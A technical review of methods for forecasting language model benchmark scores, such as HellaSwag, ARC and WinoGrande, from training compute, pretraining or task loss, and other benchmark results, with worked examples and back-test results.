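# Forecasting language model benchmark scores from training compute, with HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande as test cases

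## The benchmarks and the quantities used to forecast them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Forecasting a benchmark score means estimating that accuracy before the model is trained. The estimate can be based on the amount of computation planned for training, how well the model is expected to predict text, or the scores of existing models.

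The most obvious reason to forecast benchmark scores is that very large training runs are expensive. A developer can rarely afford one, and must choose the model's size and training text beforehand. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes the established practice of planning the large run from a set of smaller experiments. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which a developer trains small proxy models on several candidate datasets and picks the dataset whose proxy scores best. That choice is itself a forecast, because it assumes that the ranking of the small models will hold for the large ones.

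People also want to know what larger models will be able to do. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) mentions engineers and benchmark builders who wonder whether complex abilities, such as acting as an agent, will grow with scale as predictably as scores on ordinary tests.

### HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande

Much of the forecasting work uses three older multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how a described scene continues. A question in its style might begin "A man leans a ladder against the house and carries a bucket up to the gutter. He ..." and offer the endings "scoops out wet leaves and drops them into the bucket", "folds the gutter and puts it in his pocket", "paints the ladder with the roof" and "climbs into the leaves and starts to row".

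Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built HellaSwag because BERT, a 2018 language model, had quickly come close to human performance on its predecessor, SWAG, scoring over 86% against 88% for people. BERT still reached 74.8% when the researchers removed the scene from each question and left only the endings, so the machine-written wrong endings must have had a detectable style. For HellaSwag they therefore used adversarial filtering. One language model wrote many wrong endings, a second learned to tell them from real ones, and the procedure repeatedly replaced those that the second model easily identified with new ones. Crowd workers then removed wrong endings that sounded realistic. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a test on which people would score about 95% and the models of the day under 50%. Its own audit found faults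 in many of the questions.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 science questions from school tests for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) divided the questions using two simple programs. One searched a large body of web text for a matching sentence, and the other counted which words tend to occur together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the other 5,197 became ARC-Easy. "Which tool measures temperature?" would suit the Easy set, because many web pages put "thermometer" next to "temperature". A Challenge-style question might ask why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one left in the same drawer overnight. The right answer is that metal draws heat from the hand faster, but wrong options can also seem plausible, such as that the metal spoon has a lower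 temperature.

Each WinoGrande problem is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In "Nadia lent Ruth an umbrella because _ had left hers at home", the answer is Ruth. If the sentence ends with "had brought two" instead, the answer is Nadia. The format comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems on which models had reached about 90%. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models had reached this score partly by exploiting accidental word patterns. They had crowd workers write tens of thousands of new problems, trained batches of very simple classifiers on them, and removed the problems that those classifiers solved too reliably, which left about 12,300.

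| Benchmark | Year | Options | Chance level | People | Best model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT-Large) |
| ARC-Easy | 2018 | usually 4 | 25% | none reported | 62.6% (text search), leaving out the two programs that defined the set |
| ARC-Challenge | 2018 | usually 4 | 25% | none reported | 27.1% (DGEM, a neural network) |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% (RoBERTa) |

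The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The best ARC-Challenge result of 2018 was not measurably better than chance, given a margin of error of 2.5 points.

The HellaSwag and WinoGrande figures come from models fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande after training on about 41,000 problems, but only 50.4% after training on 160. Later models were instead given at most a few worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 reached 79.3% on HellaSwag this way. In *OLMES* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues measured 89.5% on HellaSwag, 97.7% on ARC-Easy and 93.7% on ARC-Challenge for Meta's Llama 3 70B. WinoGrande scores rose more slowly. Llama 3 70B scored 84.1%, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists published results of 80.2% for Llama 2 70B and 87.5% for GPT-4, both released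 in 2023.

### How a model takes a multiple-choice test

Most forecasts of these scores concern base models, which have learned to continue text and have had no further training in following instructions. A base model may not reply to a question at all; it may simply write another question. Evaluators get round this by reading its probabilities directly. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure. The evaluator appends one answer option to the question, runs the whole text through the model, and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the option. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the option's log-probability:

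log P(option | question) = Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens of the option)

After doing this for every option, the evaluator counts the one with the highest value as the model's answer.

Raw sums favour short options, since each extra token adds another negative number. Suppose the ending about the wet leaves has ten tokens and a total of −15, while a silly ending has five tokens and a total of −12. The silly ending scores higher on the raw sum. Dividing by length gives −1.5 and −2.4 per token, so the sensible ending scores higher. GPT-3's developers divided by the number of tokens for most tests, and evaluators today often divide by characters or bytes instead. For ARC, whose answers can contain unusual phrases, a common correction subtracts the log-probability that the option would have without the question. WinoGrande needs no correction because the evaluator puts each name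 into the blank and compares the probability of the rest of the sentence, which is the same string in both cases.

Accuracy gives either one point or zero for each question. Qian and colleagues note that, as a result, even if a model's probability for the right answer climbs steadily during training, its score on that question doesn't rise until that answer becomes more probable than all the others.

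An evaluator can also label the options A to D and compare the probabilities of the letters. This is closer to how people take a test, but weak models cannot do it. When Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored near chance with letters but clearly above chance when the full answer texts were scored. Strong models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with answer texts. One 7-billion-parameter model, evaluated throughout its training on a different benchmark, MMLU, learned to use the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens. A forecaster who fits a curve to small models scored one way and compares it with a large model scored the other way is comparing two different quantities, even though both are reported as scores on the same benchmark.

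The third option is to let the model generate an answer and extract its choice from the text. This is often the only option for closed models, because many commercial APIs don't return log-probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics, scored open-weight models by probability and closed models by their generated text. Generation adds variation, as Biderman and colleagues point out, because results then depend on the wording of the prompt and on how well the software finds the answer in the reply.

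Such details can determine what a developer concludes from small models. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on a different dataset, under two defensible set-ups that differed in format, normalisation, metric and averaging. The two set-ups ranked the datasets in largely opposite orders, with the best dataset under one coming out worst under the other.

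### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, so it adds four. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Its smallest sibling, with 125 million parameters and the same number of tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²⁰. The gap is a little over three orders of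 magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

The estimate leaves out the quality of the text and every improvement in training methods, so models trained with equal compute can differ in ability. It also leaves out how the developer divided the compute between model size and training data. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has the same C as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

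Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the next token in text held out from training, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the token that actually came next, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5%. Losses are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, which is a problem for forecasts that combine models from several developers.

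Forecasters use loss because it falls so regularly as training compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Their exponent for efficiently allocated compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89. This 11% reduction is small, but the trend held over many orders of magnitude, and GPT-3's developers then extended it by two more with only small deviations.

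A loss of zero would require perfectly predictable text, so later versions of the law include a floor. The common form, as Ruan and colleagues give it, is

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e.

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The constant e is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers find a, b, α, β and e by training models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitting the formula to the measured losses. Only the part of the loss above this floor follows a power law. In the simpler version with compute alone, that part forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. No derivation from first principles guarantees that the law will hold for the next model. *From Approximation to Emergence*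 (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

### From loss to a score

Accuracy cannot follow a simple power law of this kind all the way, because it has a bottom at chance and a top at 100%. Forecasters first put tests with different numbers of options on one scale with the rescaled score,

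Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance),

where Q is the accuracy. Chance becomes 0 and a perfect score 1. An accuracy of 55% on a four-option test gives (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40, while the same 55% on WinoGrande gives only 0.10. On this scale BERT-Large's HellaSwag result of 2019 was 0.30 and RoBERTa's on WinoGrande 0.58. The chance level itself can come from measurement: Krajewski and colleagues trained ten tiny models for the purpose and averaged their scores.

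The rescaled score often traces a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The standard version is

Q′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m))),

in which e is now the base of natural logarithms, m marks the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Take a four-option test and a k that makes each order of magnitude of compute add 2 to the exponent. Five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before and the third at the midpoint, would then score about 26%, 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. The same tenfold increase buys 8 points at either end and nearly 30 in the middle. A forecaster who has seen only the first two models has very little to go on in placing the midpoint.

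Several curves can fit the same points, so forecasters usually check a forecast with a back-test. They fit the curve to weaker models only, then compare its predictions with the scores of stronger models they held out. The error is normally given in percentage points, so a forecast of 72% for a model that scores 75% is off by 3 points, or 4% in relative terms. A back-test supports a forecast only for extrapolations no longer than the one it tested, so accuracy across one order of magnitude of compute is weak evidence of accuracy across three.

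Researchers can forecast a benchmark score from training compute or from existing models' scores on other benchmarks. A direct forecast predicts accuracy from compute in a single step, while a two-stage forecast predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Ruan and colleagues call a fit based on other benchmark scores an observational scaling law, and they use HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande mainly as inputs.

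## Predicting scores from training compute or loss

Forecasters can use the scores that developers publish for existing models instead of training their own. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses such scores for 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute. The scores come from MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

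Raw training compute was a poor common scale because developers had split it differently between model size and training text. Epoch AI estimated each model's loss from its parameter count N and number of training tokens D, using a formula L(N, D). It then converted that loss into scaled compute, the amount of compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while later work put the best ratio near 20. A smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3's loss with less compute, so GPT-3's scaled compute is lower than its actual training compute. The method cannot account for differences in text quality because the formula includes only N and D.

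Epoch then fitted a sigmoid from scaled compute to benchmark score and back-tested it on stronger models. Its forecasts of aggregate scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points for models with one order of magnitude more compute than those used in the fit. The error grew with how far it extrapolated, and fits to weak models alone predicted poorly on benchmarks where scores later rose steeply. Single tasks were less predictable than aggregates. More than half had errors under 10%, but some had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks.

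Epoch also forecast that BIG-Bench performance would pass 80%, which it took as the human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. It gave a roughly 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶. Developers have since trained models with about that much compute. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model and split it nearly optimally between model size and training data, so its raw and scaled compute should be similar. It is still unclear whether the forecast was right, because checking it requires the scores of such models on the same BIG-Bench tasks. Even with those scores, a model might have passed 80% early because of better training text, which Epoch's curve leaves out.

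### Two-stage forecasts

A developer can remove much of this variation by training its own small models on the text planned for the large one. Meta did this before training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and used the small models to forecast the large model's ARC-Challenge score in two stages.

In the first stage, Meta predicted the flagship model's loss from its training compute. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and identified the best model size for each compute budget. It then measured the negative log-probability that models of those sizes gave to the correct ARC-Challenge answers. This task loss is like pretraining loss but covers only the text of the correct answers. Meta fitted a linear relation between task loss and training compute and extended it to the flagship's budget.

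The second stage used a sigmoid to predict accuracy from loss. Meta fitted it to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so helped determine the upper part of the curve.

The forecast extrapolates compute by a factor of 3,800, from 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it "only slightly underestimates" the flagship's score, without giving the error in points. This is impressive, but only the compute-to-loss line had to be extrapolated that far, since the Llama 2 models already provided accuracy data at fairly low task loss. One good forecast on one benchmark is also little evidence of how often the method works.

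*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports a broader test. It forecasts scores on eight benchmarks for two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion. The forecasts were based on a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models. The targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

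The fitted formulas for HellaSwag show how the stages connect. Task loss, in bits per byte of the right answer, is

L = 11.23/N^0.20 + 60.37/D^0.26 + 0.50.

For the 7-billion-parameter model the size term comes to about 0.12 and the data term to 0.03, so L is about 0.65. The second formula is

Accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77))),

which gives roughly 86% (the published coefficients are rounded). At this point on the curve, an error of only 0.01 in L moves the predicted accuracy by about 1.4 points.

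The HellaSwag forecasts missed by 1.2 points for the smaller target and 2.1 for the larger. The ARC forecasts were much worse, with errors of 10.4 and 11.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 8.0 and 10.0 on ARC-Easy. The large models scored higher than forecast on both ARC benchmarks because extrapolating from the ladder overestimated their task loss. When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss, the ARC-Challenge errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the HellaSwag errors rose to 3.7 and 4.7. Neither kind of loss was best for every benchmark, and a forecaster has to choose between them before the large model is trained.

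Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss fluctuated between the last ten checkpoints, or saved copies, of a ladder model. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the step from loss to accuracy. HellaSwag fluctuated least and WinoGrande most, and they left WinoGrande out of the main set because it was too noisy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, WinoGrande's loss-to-accuracy fit had a relative error of 23.7%, but the complete two-stage forecast was off by only 8.9%, so the errors of the two stages must have partly cancelled.

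All of these forecasts are for models scored on the full text of the answers. The ladder of small models did not help forecast scores on lettered options, because models that small score near chance in that format. Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU scores in the letter format to within half a point, but they had to fit the accuracy curve to checkpoints of the target models, taken as far as a quarter or half of the way through training.

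### The effect of the wrong options

Task loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but a model gets the point only if that probability is higher than every other option's. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.35 to 0.45 across three models, while one wrong option stays at 0.40. The models score 0, 0 and 1 on the question. If the wrong option had reached 0.46 in the third model, that model would also have scored 0, with the same task loss.

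Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

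Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Even if so, the Ai2 forecasts for HellaSwag were within about 2 points, so a benchmark average can evidently be fairly predictable even when many of its questions are not.

Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by including the wrong options in the intermediate loss. The step from loss to accuracy became slightly more accurate on average, but small errors in the new loss caused large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to chance accuracy and 0.65 to 83%. The HellaSwag errors rose to 5.9 and 8.7 points. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately.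 They found that these probabilities usually rise with compute, along with the probability of the right answer, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such forecasts would work.

### Direct forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, avoided the intermediate loss altogether, on the grounds that errors in the first stage grow in the second. Their direct law is

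−log Q′ = A / C^α,

where Q′ is the rescaled score, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q′ by the same factor, so Q′ gets closer and closer to 1.

For example, if one model scores 55% on a four-option test at 10²⁰ FLOP and another scores 70% at 10²¹, their rescaled scores are 0.40 and 0.60. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.92 and 0.51, so ten times the compute multiplied the logarithm by about 0.56. Applying the same factor twice more gives 0.28 and 0.16, which correspond to rescaled scores of 0.75 and 0.85. The forecast is an accuracy of about 81% at 10²² FLOP and 89% at 10²³.

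A sigmoid through the same two points gives 83% and 91%. Measurement error can matter as much as the choice of curve. If the second model had scored 72% instead of 70%, the direct law would have given 84% and 91%.

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the basic law, they used only models with 20 training tokens per parameter and excluded scores less than 5 points above chance, which they considered too noisy. They fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of larger ones. The average errors were 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.2 on WinoGrande, 1.9 on ARC-Easy and 3.0 on HellaSwag.

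These errors are small, but the test extrapolated only 6.7-fold beyond the fitted compute, while the worked example above extrapolates a hundredfold. The Apple experiment does not show that the law holds that far, and the law may not carry over to a different training recipe either. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on web text alone, the law still fitted the general-knowledge benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that changing a model's architecture can also alter the exponent with which loss falls.

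Apple and Ai2 came to opposite conclusions about whether direct or two-stage forecasts are better. On Apple's models, the direct law was off by an average of 1.5 points, and two-stage forecasts by 4.4 to 4.7. This comparison is approximate, because the same paper elsewhere gives the direct law's average error as 2.0 points. At Ai2, two-stage forecasts were off by an average of about 4 points, and a one-step version by more than 30.

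The one-step methods were very different, however. Ai2's formula had seven free parameters fitted to only 16 finished models, and on one benchmark the fitted curve did not depend on model size. Apple's had two parameters fitted to many more models. Ai2's forecast was also harder, because its target models were trained on several hundred tokens per parameter and no ladder model was trained on more than 200. Apple's result is good evidence for a simple law over short extrapolations, but it does not show that one-step forecasts would be more accurate over long ones.

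### When loss is a poor guide to scores

Other researchers doubt that scores follow loss reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) scaled predictably. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

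The 39% figure depends on a strict definition, which counted a task as predictable only if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Sigmoid-like jumps counted as irregular, although Epoch, Meta and Ai2 all used sigmoids in their forecasts. Some of the other 28 tasks can therefore still be forecast, but a forecaster who assumed a linear trend would often have been wrong.

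The choice of text for measuring loss also affects how well loss predicts scores. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When it was measured on computer programs, the C4 models scored much higher on HellaSwag even where their loss was worse. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, which helps a model predict programs but not the everyday events that HellaSwag tests. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the same change of validation text reversed which collection looked better.

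One reply is that such comparisons mix models trained on different data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability when the training data stays the same, even if model size, architecture or tokenizer changes. This supports the practice at Meta, Ai2 and Apple of training small models on the text intended for the large one. But even if two models with equal loss have equal scores, a forecaster still has to estimate the score at a loss that no model has yet reached.

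In the 2026 paper, the researchers trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a clear scaling law for loss. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Poor tuning may therefore cause some of the irregularity in small-scale forecasts.

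### Forecasts made during training

Two methods from 2026 replace average loss with more detailed information from a training run already under way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) runs an expert's worked solutions through the model and records, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. It combines ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 possible proxies for benchmark accuracy.

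They tested the proxies on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. To choose among the 80 proxies, they fitted each one to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the one that extrapolated best to the second half. They call this choice "post hoc" in their conclusion, but it did not use the final score. The chosen proxy's average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

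Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced a fixed formula with NeuNeu, a small neural network trained on the accuracy records of 144 public training runs. NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities the language model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the remaining 80%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for logistic curves, a form of sigmoid.

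The errors on the commonsense benchmarks, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Patel and colleagues: proxy | Same run: loss curve | Same run: compute curve | Hu and colleagues: NeuNeu | Same runs: logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

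The proxy results come from one run and one final checkpoint, so a near-perfect result such as the loss curve's error of 0.1 on ARC-Easy could easily be luck. NeuNeu was tested more broadly, including on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained only on data from models of 1 billion or fewer. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true later losses, but they did not use the new run's early scores, which were available to NeuNeu and account for much of its lead. A version of NeuNeu with no information about loss or token probabilities was off by only 0.9 points on HellaSwag.

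NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow. Because NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of a training run, a developer could use it to decide whether to continue training a model, but not whether to start.

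## Predicting scores from a model's other benchmark results

Forecasters who use published models have little data to work with, because a model family, meaning models of several sizes built to one recipe, usually has only three to five members. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating from a single family typically takes at least five models and is unreliable even then. Two larger families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave a good forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

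Pooling model families gives more data points, but developers differ widely in how much ability their models gain from a given amount of compute. Three models from the same collection illustrate this (scores in percent).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 63.8 | 52.9 | 72.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 77.7 | 53.1 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
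| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 76.4 | 50.4 | 72.1 | 30.9 |

BLOOM used more than four times the compute of Llama 2 7B and scored lower on all four tests. Phi-1.5, whose training text was largely synthetic, came within two points of Llama 2 7B on three of the tests with about a seventieth of the compute. No curve that rises with compute can fit all three models. Epoch's scaled compute corrects only part of this mismatch, because it doesn't account for text quality. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of ability taken from the scores themselves.

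### From eight scores to three components

The study compiled scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and XWinograd (a multilingual relative of WinoGrande).

Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the eight columns contain a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis removes it. The first component is the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, the second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the table and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers per model are almost enough to reconstruct all eight scores.

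The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmark scores. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

Three equations connect the components to the benchmarks, to compute and to the score that the forecaster wants. In the first,

B_i ≈ γ_i1 S₁ + γ_i2 S₂ + γ_i3 S₃,

B_i is a model's score on benchmark i, measured from the average of all the models. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and each γ is a weight linking the benchmark to a component. The second equation holds within one family:

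S_k ≈ θ_k log C + ν_k.

Here k is 1, 2 or 3, C is training compute, θ_k is the rate at which the family turns compute into component k, and ν_k sets the family's starting level. The third gives the forecast:

Y ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Y is the score on the target benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the standard sigmoid. The weights β and the constant α come from fitting the equation to models already evaluated on the target benchmark.

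Only θ and ν differ between families, so the method assumes that two models with the same components will get the same target score, whoever trained them and however much compute they used. Ruan and colleagues checked the second equation by plotting components against log compute. Within each family, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. The lines for the second and third components fit less closely.

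### Equivalent compute

The sum inside the sigmoid, which can be called P, is hard to interpret by itself. Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a reference family would have needed to reach the same P. Suppose the reference family follows

P = 0.8 log₁₀ C − 18,

and a model from another family has P = 0.4, which corresponds to a target score of about 60%. Solving for compute gives log₁₀ C = (0.4 + 18)/0.8 = 23, so the model matches 10²³ FLOP of the reference family. If its developer used only 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, the model was about three times as efficient. That ratio applies to one target benchmark, since a different target would have different weights β and so a different P.

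The reference family was Llama 2. Two of the fitted formulas predict GSM8K scores, one with and one without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. At 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of Llama 2 compute, the formulas predict scores of about 6% without it and 17% with it. At ten times the compute, they predict 17% and 61%, so the predicted benefit grows from about 10 points to more than 40. A developer who tried chain-of-thought prompting only on small models could easily have dismissed it.

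Rewriting the same formulas in terms of the original benchmarks shows which scores affect P most. With chain-of-thought prompting, ten extra points on MMLU add 0.50 to P, while ten on WinoGrande add 0.10. Without it, they add 0.15 and 0.08. A higher WinoGrande score therefore predicts almost no extra gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and a higher HellaSwag score predicts a slightly smaller gain. These weights describe how scores moved together in past models, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately trained for one of the skills.

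### How the forecasts performed

For the main back-test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The targets included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and doing arithmetic, all tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps. Forecasts from the components had much smaller squared errors than forecasts from training compute. Many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks the researchers made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value.

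Some forecasts failed. The one for transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet missed the actual trend, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

The back-test used three components, the number that worked best across most of the experiments, so it may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. For a better check, Ruan and colleagues applied the formulas they had published in May 2024 to 20 models released by the start of September. These included Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B. The forecasts were good for tasks on which models supposedly improve suddenly. Those for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting were somewhat off, though still better than forecasts from compute.

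They also tried the method on agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out a task over many steps. The researchers held out the top tenth of models on each benchmark, fitted the method to the rest and predicted the held-out scores closely. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard, so the result rests on very few models. A compute curve could not have included either model, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed their training compute. HumanEval had the largest weight on both benchmarks. HellaSwag and WinoGrande had little weight, and HellaSwag's was negative on AgentBoard.

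All of these forecasts start from scores the new model already has. Someone planning a model has no such scores and must estimate its components from the trend of its family, which again leaves only a few sizes to fit. The method is more useful for predicting an expensive or new test from cheap, familiar ones. It saves money there because 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, although random selections did much worse.

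Past correlations can also fail when developers change how they train models. Phi, for example, benefited from chain-of-thought prompting at a lower equivalent compute than other families, but its gains then grew more slowly. Test questions leaked into training data cause a similar problem because they raise an input score without raising the ability it is meant to measure.

### Forecasting from release dates

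Forecasters can avoid needing a model's other benchmark scores by predicting the intermediate measure too. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, back-tested six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted either the first principal component or an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to other models' answers.

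To forecast the performance of future agents, Apollo predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. It predicted that by the beginning of 2026, the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs. For general-purpose agents with little effort spent on improving their performance, it predicted 54%. The method left out gains from letting models compute for longer while answering, so some of the researchers thought the forecasts were too low.

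By late April 2026 the best score was 93.9%, according to a co-creator of the benchmark who commented in an online discussion of *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. This is 7 points above Apollo's forecast, but it comes almost four months after the forecast date, so it doesn't show that the forecast was too low. It also has no bearing on the 54% figure, which was for agents with much less tuning.

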